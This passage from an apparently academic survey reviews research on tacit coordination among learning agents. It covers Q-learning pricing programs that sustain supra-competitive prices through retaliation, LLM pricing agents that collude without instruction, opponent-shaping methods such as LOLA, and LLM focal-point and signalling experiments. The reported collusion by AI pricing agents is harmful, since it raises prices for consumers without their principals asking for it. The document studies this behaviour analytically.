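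The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.15, and the discount factor $\delta$ was 0.95. At first the programs chose prices at random. The probability of a random choice then fell to 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. A run ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

Over 1,000 runs, the programs captured an average of 85% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought over Nash pricing. Calvano and colleagues call this percentage the *profit gain*. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

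### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone are not evidence of collusion, since a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. So once the programs had settled, the researchers took control of one program for a single period and made it cut its price. Both programs then followed the rules they had learned.

The other program retaliated. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

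The demand formula shows why the cut did not pay. At 1.78, each seller earns 0.322 per period. A seller that cuts to 1.58 while its rival stays put earns 0.353, a gain of 0.031. In the next period both charge about 1.55, and each earns about 0.251, which is 0.071 less than before. With the discount factor of 0.95, the balance after two periods is already negative:

$$0.031 - 0.95 \times 0.071 \approx -0.036$$

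The later periods of low prices add to the loss. On average, this cut reduced the seller's discounted profits by about 3%. Against a rival that never reacted, the same seller could have undercut in every period and earned almost 10% more. Across all runs, more than 95% of forced cuts to the most tempting price were unprofitable.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that retaliation needs. Programs without memory cannot punish a past price cut, and their profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone could produce (up to 12%). Punishment should not deter programs that give future profits little weight, and with a discount factor of 0.35 the gain fell to 16%.

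After being forced to cut its price slightly, a program often cut it again as soon as it regained control, even though its rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues reason that the program must have been anticipating punishment, since it otherwise had no reason to go lower. In a sense it was, because its estimates reflected what had usually followed such situations in training. But it was looking up its price in a finished table, and with learning switched off it would have charged the same price against a rival that never punished price cuts.

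Those tables were specific to the partner each program had learned with. Pairing settled programs with new partners cut the profit gain from 85% to about 20%. The programs were still learning but no longer experimenting, and they first repeated prices that had worked with their old partners. They then settled on new high prices in less than a tenth of the original learning time, with a somewhat lower profit gain. Each original pair had thus developed something close to a convention, with prices and reactions that could have been different, although unlike the rule of keeping right, it needed a threat to sustain it.

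### High prices without a threat

An alternative explanation is that the high prices result from how the programs learn. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that operate batteries and concluded that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, applies this idea to the pricing experiment. In this account, each program forms its first estimates while its rival is also experimenting. These estimates can be badly wrong once both stop, and the programs correct them too slowly, so they miss profitable price cuts.

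This market shows how large the error could be. The best single price against a rival that picks among the 15 prices at random is 1.58. Two sellers that learned this price and never revised it would both charge well above the Nash price, for a profit gain of about 38%, with no threat involved.

Lambin's explanation also implies that the programs may retaliate and charge high prices without the retaliation causing the high prices. A forced price cut can't show whether it does. Removing the programs' memory tests this, because programs without memory can't retaliate. Lambin finds that such programs also reach high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market, whereas Calvano and colleagues found only modest gains.

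Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied to the wider criticism by distinguishing "genuine" from "spurious" collusion. They compared two ways of making programs explore in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who pay up to 2. Programs without memory that explored at random almost always settled on the lowest price above cost, about 1.07. Other programs without memory started with unrealistically high estimates for every price and tried each one until its estimate fell. These settled on much higher prices. Forced price cuts led to retaliation when patient programs with memory had explored at random, but not when the high prices came from optimistic starting estimates in programs that were short-sighted or had no memory.

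The reply confirms that spurious collusion exists and that a forced deviation can expose it. But it used a different market, and its rate of random exploration fell 100 times as fast as in the 2020 experiment, so it does not settle the disagreement with Lambin.

### Whether the response is a punishment

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that a price war after a forced cut is not enough to establish collusion. They reduce the market to two prices, high (monopoly) and low (Nash). Each seller earns 0.3375 when both charge the high price and 0.2229 when both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts alone earns 0.3679, and its rival earns 0.1180. A rule now needs only four entries, one for each situation, and den Boer and colleagues give this pair as a counterexample:

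| Last period | Seller A's next price | Seller B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged the high price | High | High |
| Own price high, rival's low | High | Low |
| Own price low, rival's high | Low | High |
| Both charged the low price | High | High |

If the experimenter forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses money from the cut if the discount factor is above 0.27, so the low prices look like punishment. But the sellers' rules are not in equilibrium, because A never reacts when B undercuts. B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per period.

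Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would expose a one-sided pair, since a cut by B goes unpunished. The 2020 results also limit how common such pairs can have been. The two programs were identical before training, so the experimenters would have forced the seller whose cuts go unpunished about half the time. Fewer than 5% of forced cuts were profitable, so at most about one run in ten can have produced a one-sided pair.

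In their own simulations with two prices, den Boer and colleagues found that 41% of pairs settled on a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*. A seller using it charges the high price if both sellers made the same choice last time and the low price otherwise. Another 2.4% learned *grim trigger*, in which a seller charges the low price forever after any price cut, and 3.6% always charged the low price. The remaining 53% were not in equilibrium, although both sellers charged the high price about three-quarters of the time overall.

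Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Den Boer and colleagues require each rule to be the best reply in every situation, including those that never arise. Calvano and colleagues mainly checked the situations that the programs reached. By that standard, both programs played exact best replies in about half of the runs, and on average a program gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit. A program this close to its best reply must be facing a rival that responds to undercutting, because otherwise it would be missing a gain of almost 10%.

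Den Boer and colleagues also object that average price curves could hide runs with no punishment. They propose defining punishment precisely, counting the runs that fit the definition, and testing lasting price increases as well as cuts. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price increases also set off price wars. Raising a price does not harm the rival, so the retaliation is hard to explain as a deterrent to undercutting. Some programs settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them. Calvano and colleagues answer that punishing price increases is compatible with genuine collusion, since grim trigger does it too, but they call it puzzling. This punishment suggests that the programs react to any departure from their usual prices, whether or not it harms them.

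*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can learn "self-punishment", in which a seller that cuts its price then keeps it low whatever the rival does. This makes the cut unprofitable even though neither seller responds to the other. In the 2020 experiment, the other program also dropped its price, so self-punishment cannot be the whole explanation.

A last test changes the opponent's learning method. Den Boer and colleagues matched a Q-learner against Exp3, a standard algorithm that favours prices that have earned high profits and keeps no record of the rival's last move. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 the monopoly profit. When Exp3 replaced one of them, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26, so a firm would have little reason to choose Q-learning. But the comparison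 covers about 84,500 periods, and at the end the Q-learner was still picking prices at random 71% of the time. The result therefore applies to an untrained Q-learner and doesn't show how a settled one would treat a rival that undercuts it.

The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can reach collusion only on timescales too long to matter to a firm, and that the programs' identical settings and starting times would themselves suggest an explicit cartel agreement. These are strong objections to using the experiment to forecast real markets. They are less relevant to what the programs do once their strategies have settled and one is forced to cut its price. There is good evidence that the programs respond to the cut, but the evidence that this response causes the high prices is still disputed.

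Human players are a kind of opponent that the programs did not train with. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners used a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. When they shared a market with people, outcomes varied greatly because people used many different strategies against them.

### Language models that set prices

Language models write plans that experimenters can read and alter, whereas a Q-learner's reasons are hidden in a table of numbers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

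In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), researchers looked for the cause by first searching the agents' written plans for worries about price wars. They then rewound finished simulations to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans and notes with text expressing such a worry, and let the simulation continue. Prices rose significantly.

Agents given P1, the prompt that produced higher prices, wrote more about keeping prices up and reacting to competitors, and their pricing records fitted a pattern of reward and punishment more closely. Agents given the other prompt, P2, wrote more about undercutting and exploring. P2 itself encouraged undercutting, since it mentions that undercutting rivals increases sales, according to *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025).

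Implanting text in an agent's plans shows that a written worry about price wars is enough to cause higher prices. But a language model tends to follow whatever its own notes contain, so showing that it anticipates a particular competitor would require a different experiment. The experimenter would have to leave the plans alone and change the record of how that competitor reacted to earlier price cuts. An agent that anticipates the competitor should cut prices more readily when the record shows that the competitor did not respond to past cuts.

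*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varies two things that retaliation depends on, the agents' patience and their access to market data. Its prompts make agents more or less patient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter horizons, and some agents see less data than others. In the paper's theoretical model, unequal patience undermines collusion because the less patient agent is more tempted to undercut, and unequal data undermines it because an agent that cannot reliably detect a price cut cannot credibly threaten to punish it. If prices stayed high when one agent could no longer detect cuts, the threat of retaliation would be a poor explanation for the high prices.

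Agents may also coordinate because they receive the same text. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), two sellers share one prompt, which starts with no extra instruction and evolves over repeated rounds of play. The agents exchange no messages, but a shared prompt can give them a common convention, as a shared training run can. Pairing sellers whose prompts evolved separately would show how much of their coordination depends on sharing a prompt.

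### Learning that takes account of the opponent's learning

The pricing programs treated their rivals as part of the environment, and any effect one program had on what the other learned was accidental. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually known as LOLA, Foerster, Chen and colleagues built that effect into the learning rule.

Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that define two agents' policies, and let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be their expected rewards. A *naive learner* treats its opponent as fixed and moves in the direction that raises its own reward:

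$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take such a step, and maximises the reward it will receive afterwards:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

The opponent's step $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, so the agent can change what its opponent learns by changing its own policy. To a first approximation, the update becomes

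$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \alpha\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2\right)\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$$

The last term multiplies the effect of agent 1's policy on agent 2's learning by the benefit to agent 1 of the resulting change.

The usual test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in *LOQA* (2024), mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. Consider a simplified version in which Bob cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Alice returns his last act of cooperation with probability $x$, and otherwise defects. Their average rewards are

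$$V_A = -2 + 2y - xy, \qquad V_B = -2 + 2xy - y$$

If Alice is a naive learner, she considers only that raising $x$ lowers her own reward at the rate $y$, so she returns less and less cooperation. Bob's reward changes with $y$ at the rate $2x - 1$, so once $x$ drops below one half he learns to stop cooperating, and both end up defecting. A LOLA Alice adds $2\eta(2 - x)$ to her gradient, because returning more cooperation teaches Bob to cooperate and she benefits when he does. At $x = y = 0.5$ with $\eta = 1/3$, the naive gradient is −0.5 and the LOLA gradient is +0.5, so the naive learner lowers $x$ and the LOLA learner raises it.

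*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat in the full game, cooperating after the opponent cooperates and defecting after it defects. The prediction that produced this policy happens during training. A trained agent only repeats its opponent's last move, so it would answer a forced defection with a defection, much as the pricing programs answered a forced price cut, without predicting anything during play.

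The prediction can also be wrong, as when two LOLA agents misjudge each other because each assumes a naive opponent. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its opponent without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to the same cause. To make learning more stable, it restores a term that LOLA had dropped from the update.

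### Working out the opponent during the game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with *sequence models*, networks that take the whole history of an episode as input. Such an agent can adapt to its opponent during a game while its weights stay the same, which is called *in-context learning*.

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. They faced another learning agent in half of their training episodes and a simple player in the rest. Each simple player was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random, so the simple players varied widely. An agent had to work out which kind of opponent it faced using only the opponent's moves.

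Agents trained in this mixed pool learned to cooperate with one another. They did so with A2C, a standard method that adjusts a policy towards higher reward, and with a new method called *predictive policy improvement*. The new method trains a model $p$ to predict the whole course of play, uses it to simulate what would follow each action, and favours actions with a high simulated return $\hat{Q}$:

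$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\,\exp\left(\beta\,\hat{Q}(x,a)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history so far, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the return counts. These agents have a partner model in the strict sense, because they directly use a forecast of the opponent's behaviour to choose actions. The A2C agents have no such explicit step, but they may have learned a routine that serves the same purpose.

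Weis and colleagues tested their explanation with two ablations, training runs that each leave something out. In the first, they told the agent at the start of every episode which opponent it faced and, if that opponent was a simple player, its five probabilities. In the second, agents trained only against one other learning agent. Both led to mutual defection, with 10 random seeds in each condition.

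The first ablation is more informative because it kept the variety of opponents and removed only the need to identify them. However, the label also lets an agent keep a separate policy for facing other learners, without carrying over the habits it needs against simple players. The second ablation removed both the simple players and the initial training on their games, so we can't tell which of the two changes mattered.

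The researchers then rebuilt the process one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against simple players. It learned to adapt to each one within an episode and reach the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The newcomer learned *extortion*, which means rewarding the opponent just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share.
3. They paired two extortionate agents and let both continue to learn. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then through changes to the weights.

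The second step works only because the frozen agent still responds to incentives during a game, which lets the newcomer shape its behaviour. Adapting to its opponent thus made the agent exploitable, and cooperation emerged when both agents could exploit each other.

### What different opponents reveal

"Frozen" can describe very different opponents. The fixed partners in the Prediction Game followed a timetable regardless of what the others did. Once a pricing program has settled, its rule is frozen but still reacts to the last price. Weis and colleagues' frozen agent can change its strategy within an episode.

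| Opponent | What an agent must do to succeed | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed pattern | Predict the next move | Whether the agent ever expects a reaction to its own moves |
| Follows a fixed rule that reacts | Take the reaction into account | Whether it predicts the reaction or memorised what pays against this opponent |
| Naive learner | Influence what the opponent learns | Whether the influence is planned or a by-product of training |
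| Frozen weights, adapts during the game | Influence how the opponent adapts | Whether the same approach works on a different adaptive opponent |
| Learns and tries to influence in return | Reach a good outcome while both sides change | Which agent's expectations produced the outcome |

An opponent that adapts is the most realistic test and the hardest to interpret, because both agents' behaviour changes at once. Freezing the opponent lets an experimenter vary one reaction at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a trained agent could play against one frozen opponent that always cooperates and another that plays tit-for-tat. Both opponents cooperate as long as the agent does, but if it defects once, the first keeps cooperating and the second retaliates. An agent that anticipates should then keep defecting against the first, which earns it 0 per round instead of −1, and return to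 cooperating with the second. An agent with a fixed habit of cooperation would treat both the same way, as would a settled pricing program whose rival's price stayed high whatever the program did.

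## Language-model agents asked to coordinate without prior contact

Two language models that have never interacted have still both learned from human writing. If they are asked to name the same city and both answer "Paris", each may have predicted the other's answer. They may also have answered "Paris" because that is what they usually say when asked for a city. Economists faced the same ambiguity when studying people and designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

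### Picking, guessing and matching

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out from the rest. When two people win a prize for both calling heads or both calling tails, they tend to choose heads, although tails would work equally well. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who had to match a partner with people who only had to pick an answer. In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues added a third group, who had to guess what someone else had picked.

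Suppose people's favourite number is 7. People asked only to pick a number will often say 7, and two of them will sometimes agree by coincidence. People asked to guess someone else's pick will also say 7 if they know it is popular. But people asked to match a partner may say 1, because it is the first whole number and both can recognise that it stands out.

A difference between picking and guessing therefore shows that people take account of what others like. In level-k terms, someone who picks plays at level 0 and someone who guesses plays at level 1. Players at higher levels would match by repeating the most popular guess, so they would say 7 too. If people answer differently when matching than when guessing, their reasoning goes beyond these levels. To answer 1, a player has to ask which rule would work best if both players followed it, which economists call *team reasoning*.

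### The same questions for language models

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 language models twelve open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. They kept the picking and matching conditions, and replaced guessing with a condition that rewarded partners for giving different answers. They collected the data in November 2025, asking each model each question 50 times per condition.

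Their measure is the *agreement rate*, the probability that two independent answers are the same:

$$A = \sum_r p_r\, q_r$$

where $p_r$ and $q_r$ are the probabilities that the first and second player give answer $r$.

| Pair | Pick any answer | Match the partner | Differ from the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

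Two copies of a program that always gives the same answer would score 100% in every column without predicting anything. The 72% is therefore less informative than the rise from 58%, which shows that the models responded to the instruction. Some of their answers changed as Schelling would expect. For example, the number 1 rose from 5.8% of answers when models picked a number to 78.8% when they tried to match.

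Only the matching and differing prompts told the models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking prompt for 14 of the models, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%, so the effect of trying to match is probably larger than the table suggests. Not every model showed this effect. Copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 92% of the time when picking, 92% when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ. For three other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, copies agreed less often when trying to match than when picking.

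Asking a model to answer differently from its copy is a useful test because prediction alone does not help. If a model reasons that it should pick an obscure city, its copy will likely pick the same one. The solution is to choose at random. With $n$ equally likely answers, this avoids a match with probability $(n-1)/n$, or 96% for the letters of the alphabet. The models could do this reasonably well. When the researchers had them list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time.

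The models' written reasoning changed more than their answers between picking and matching. Another language model sorted the reasoning by type. The share that considered what a partner would find obvious, or which option stood out from the rest, was 68 percentage points higher for matching than for picking, while agreement was only 14 points higher. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy also changed what they wrote about the partner, but it raised agreement by 1.7 points when they tried to match and lowered it by 2.0 points when they tried to differ. The models adjust to the type of game, but these results give little sign that they adjust to a particular partner.

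Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, reran Bardsley and colleagues' experiments in full, including the guessing condition. The original participants, in Amsterdam and Nottingham, chose from short lists of options. The table gives the *normalised coordination index*, the probability that two answers match multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1.

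| Questions | Players | Pick | Guess | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam | Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham | Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham | Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

In Amsterdam, human scores rose mostly from guessing to matching, which suggests team reasoning. In Nottingham, they rose mostly from picking to guessing, so predicting other people's preferences may have been nearly enough to coordinate. The Qwen models' scores change little across conditions. The Llama models score lower for guessing than for picking, but 0.45 to 0.49 higher for matching than for guessing. In Nottingham, that rise is more than twice the human one, which suggests that the Llama models responded to the instruction to match.

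The models' high scores may still have little to do with focal points. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who had to guess or match mostly chose Florida, while the models almost always chose the first option listed. Aharon and colleagues presented every question in three random orders, with 30 runs of each. If a model always chooses the first of five options, its choices will match whenever the order is the same, and one time in five when the order is different. Over the 90 runs, its expected index is about 2.3, higher than all but one of the models' scores in the table. This assumes that all models in a family saw the same three orders; otherwise, the expected index would be lower.

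When the prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. This gave them a matching index of 2.86, almost the same as the 2.88 for humans. But a model that chooses Ontario will fail to coordinate with a person who chooses Florida, and an index calculated separately for each group does not measure this. More reasoning did not reliably help. When GPT-oss-120B, an open model, reasoned at greater length, it often settled on the first option in the list.

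### When a private code is worth the risk

In these games, giving the same answer is enough. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, also tested nine games that demand more, including Cat & Dog, the game with the light and the barrier that Hu and colleagues used to explain off-belief learning. Removing the barrier guarantees Alice and Bob a total of 5 points, while signalling with the light earns 10 if Bob then names the right animal and −10 if he names the wrong one. If Bob reads the signal as she intends with probability $p$, signalling is worth

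$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

This exceeds 5 only if $p$ is greater than 0.75. If "on" is equally likely to mean either animal, $p$ is one half and signalling is worth nothing on average. Suppose a fraction $q$ of players think "on" should mean "cat" and the rest think it should mean "dog". Two random players then share a code with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which passes 0.75 only when about 85% of players favour the same code, so a mild shared preference would not be enough.

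Bob's decision is different because the safe 5 points are gone by the time he sees a signal. He can end the game and receive half a point, so guessing is worthwhile if $p$ is above 0.525. If he guesses at even odds, he loses only half a point on average compared with ending the game, which is less than Alice can lose by choosing wrongly.

The prompts told the models that independently developed agents would play together and that they should aim for a high score in such pairings. Most pairs still scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It considered taking the guaranteed 5 points but decided to signal, reasoning that turning a light on usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that "the natural convention" was for the light to mean a dog.

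Hayler and colleagues then put each model in the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not tell the animal from the light. A likely reason is that each request mentions only one animal. A model that sees a cat can decide that "on" means "cat", then decide in a separate request with a dog that "on" means "dog". Grok averaged −0.75 points with a copy of itself, which is statistically indistinguishable from the zero expected from blind guessing. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the barrier when playing Alice and usually ended the game when playing Bob and seeing only a signal.

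### Changing the words, the language and the partner

The researchers next changed the description of the game but kept the payoffs the same. When the signal was a red or blue light instead of a light that was on or off, the GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the game into German also changed the models' behavior.

Hayler and colleagues conclude that wording influences the models arbitrarily. This is too strict for some of the changes, because when two codes earn the same score, only wording can make one more likely than the other. A good predictor might reasonably trust "on" and "off" more than "red" and "blue", so the GPT models' shift could be sensible. Qwen3-14B's behaviour is harder to defend because, as Alice, it ended the game for 1 point more often with the coloured lights, and even more often in German, although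 removing the barrier is worth 5 points whatever code the partner prefers.

In another test, each model was told that an identical instance of itself was playing the other role. A model with a settled code could then signal safely and earn the full 10 points. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, but it now turned the light on for both animals, so the light didn't show which one it had seen. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo saw a dog, they removed the barrier around 50% of the time, down from over 95%.

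In response to this prompt, the models did part of what anticipation requires by changing their actions with the description of the partner. They apparently did so because they expected a copy to understand them, but that expectation was wrong. Copies readily agree on a city because they tend to give the same answer to the same question, but they can fail at Cat & Dog, where Alice and Bob receive different questions and Alice's answer has to vary with the animal. Being alike gives them a shared code only if the model applies the same code in both roles and in every case.

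A program needs a convention fixed in advance. When Hayler and colleagues had models write programs for both roles, the programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play, but −0.51 when the two roles came from different models' programs. GPT-5.2's programs scored 9.54 with one another across separate runs and −3.03 with other models' programs. Gemini 3 Pro's scored 10.00 and −1.63. Each of these models had a stable convention that the others did not share. Some programs paired "cat" with "on" because they treated both as the first option, while others paired "cat" with "off" because they treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1. Alphabetical order does not give a consistent pairing across languages either, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

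Such ordering rules can still predict a partner's behaviour well. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, a card game with a similar structure, the safe choice scores 8, a shared code scores 10 and a mismatch scores 0, so signalling is worthwhile if the partner shares the code with probability above 0.8. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them paired the first card with the first action, so relying on this unstated code was better than making the safe choice.

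The programs did worse when two rules conflicted. In one lever game, one lever pays 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and a different lever has a big red arrow beside it. Either rule would work if every model used it, but Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

Despite these results, programs written by language models can coordinate with strangers. Those in Chirra and colleagues' kitchen experiments did so very well, but newer models wrote them and had up to two hours to test and revise them, and the cooks could establish a signal during the game.

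### Newer models and longer reasoning

The researchers also tested three newer models as Alice. The table gives the share of cases in which each removed the barrier, at three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning made all three more cautious, Claude Opus 5 by far the most. Greater general ability did not guarantee a better choice, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues report that two smaller models scored lower with more reasoning because they more often imagined that they shared a convention. The drop is fairly clear for GPT-5 mini, which fell from 3.23 points at the low reasoning setting to 0.86 at the high one. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores of 1.20, −0.75 and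 0.41 have standard errors of about 1 and show no reliable trend.

Hayler and colleagues caution that failure in Cat & Dog does not show whether a model reasons poorly about its partner or fails to notice that no convention exists. They think both contribute. One way to separate the two would be to tell Alice what share of possible partners reads "on" as "cat", and vary that share from 50% to 100%, so that she no longer has to notice that the convention is missing. A model that can reason about its partner should then switch from the barrier to the light at about 75%. If it used the light at every percentage, the problem would be in how it uses its prediction of the partner's response.

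### Agreeing on principles instead of codes

Developers might agree on general advice for their agents even if they cannot agree on conventions for every game. Hayler and colleagues call such advice a *coordination-friendly definition* and add it to each agent's prompt. Their handwritten version tells agents to avoid actions that rely on roles the players could swap, or on a signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace.

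In Cat & Dog, the advice worked completely. All sixteen pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every game. Showing the models examples of good coordination from three other games did not work as reliably. However, the advice nearly describes the mistake that Cat & Dog sets up. A model can follow it without estimating how its partner will read a signal, so the improvement does not show that the models anticipate their partners better.

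This caution can lower scores in other games. In one, the players repeat a version of Cat & Dog for ten rounds, so they can use a safe first round to establish a code and rely on it afterwards. Always taking the safe option earns 50 points. Without the advice, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both averaged exactly 50. Hayler and colleagues count this game among those in which the advice reduced failures, despite the lower averages, because they define a failure as a total of 49.5 or less.

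The advice also lowered the programs' scores in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the common ordering rule had worked well. Scores for programs from different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 points available from the safe choice. Telling agents to avoid arbitrary codes helps when partners probably disagree about the code and hurts when they probably agree, so agents still need to estimate whether their partners will agree.

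The researchers then had a language model revise the advice over many rounds, keeping versions that improved the scores of Grok's programs in two of the games. The final version is about a third as long as the handwritten one and calls for actions that would be "reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It also improved Grok's scores more than the handwritten version did when Grok chose its moves directly, although training had used only programs. Neither version improved the models' scores in a small version of Hanabi, where many failures occurred because one player assumed that every hinted card was safe to play but the partner had not followed that rule.

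### Ten agents guess a number

Some tasks reward agents for behaving differently from one another. In a game from *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten copies of GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They never see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are.

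Suppose ten agents must each guess a number so that their guesses add up to 87. If they all guess 8, the total is 80, and if they all guess 9, it is 90. Agents that all react the same way will swing between these two totals forever. They need something like seven 9s and three 8s, but nobody has told them which agents should guess higher.

Riedl randomly assigned 200 groups to each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, a short description of a fictional person. The third kept the personas and asked agents to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

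To look for coordination, the study splits up the information that two agents' current guesses, $X_i$ and $X_j$, give about some future outcome $T$:

$$I(\{X_i, X_j\};\, T) = U_i + U_j + R + S$$

$U_i$ and $U_j$ are the information that only one of the guesses provides, $R$ (redundancy) is the information that either guess would provide, and $S$ (*synergy*) is the information that only the two together provide. The third robot described earlier goes left whenever X and Y have just made the same move. This is pure synergy, because only the two moves together predict what it does. If X and Y always moved alike and the third robot copied them, the information would be entirely redundant.

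In one test, $T$ is the pair's own next guesses. Another test asks whether the group's error $V$, the amount by which its total misses the target, predicts the next error better than the individual guesses do:

$$I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Riedl compares the results with two kinds of shuffled data. The first shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which leaves the total unchanged but removes any consistent roles, such as one agent always guessing high. A value above this baseline points to stable roles. The second rearranges the rounds in short blocks, keeping all the guesses from each round together but disrupting the order of events. A value above this baseline points to dependence over time.

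### What asking about other agents changed

In the test based on the group's error, about 3.5% of the 600 runs exceeded the time-shuffled baseline at the 5% significance level. A well-calibrated test would give about 5% even with no effect, so the runs taken individually offer no evidence of synergy, but a joint test of all the runs was highly significant. Many runs being slightly above their baselines could explain both results, but so could a small bias common to every run.

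Dependence over time can also arise without agents thinking about one another. The total determines the feedback, and the feedback influences everyone's next guess. If individual guesses are noisy, a single guess reveals little about the total, so the total can predict the next round better than the separate guesses do, even if every agent ignores the others. Riedl tries to remove this effect by subtracting the behaviour of simulated agents that mechanically halve the range. When the study also sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only groups with the third prompt still showed synergy between pairs ($p$ = 0.025). But the simulated agents all guess alike, so they do not reproduce independent noise, and the check addresses only part of the problem.

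The prompt had clearer effects on other measures. Three agents' guesses together gave detectable information about the group's next error with the prompt about other agents ($p$ < 0.001), but not with the plain or persona prompts. Agents in groups given that prompt about other agents also differed more consistently from one another. They may simply have been following the prompt, which suggested that agents might take high and low roles and told them to complement the group. They could not observe any particular partner, so they could at most respond to imagined partners and to the group's total.

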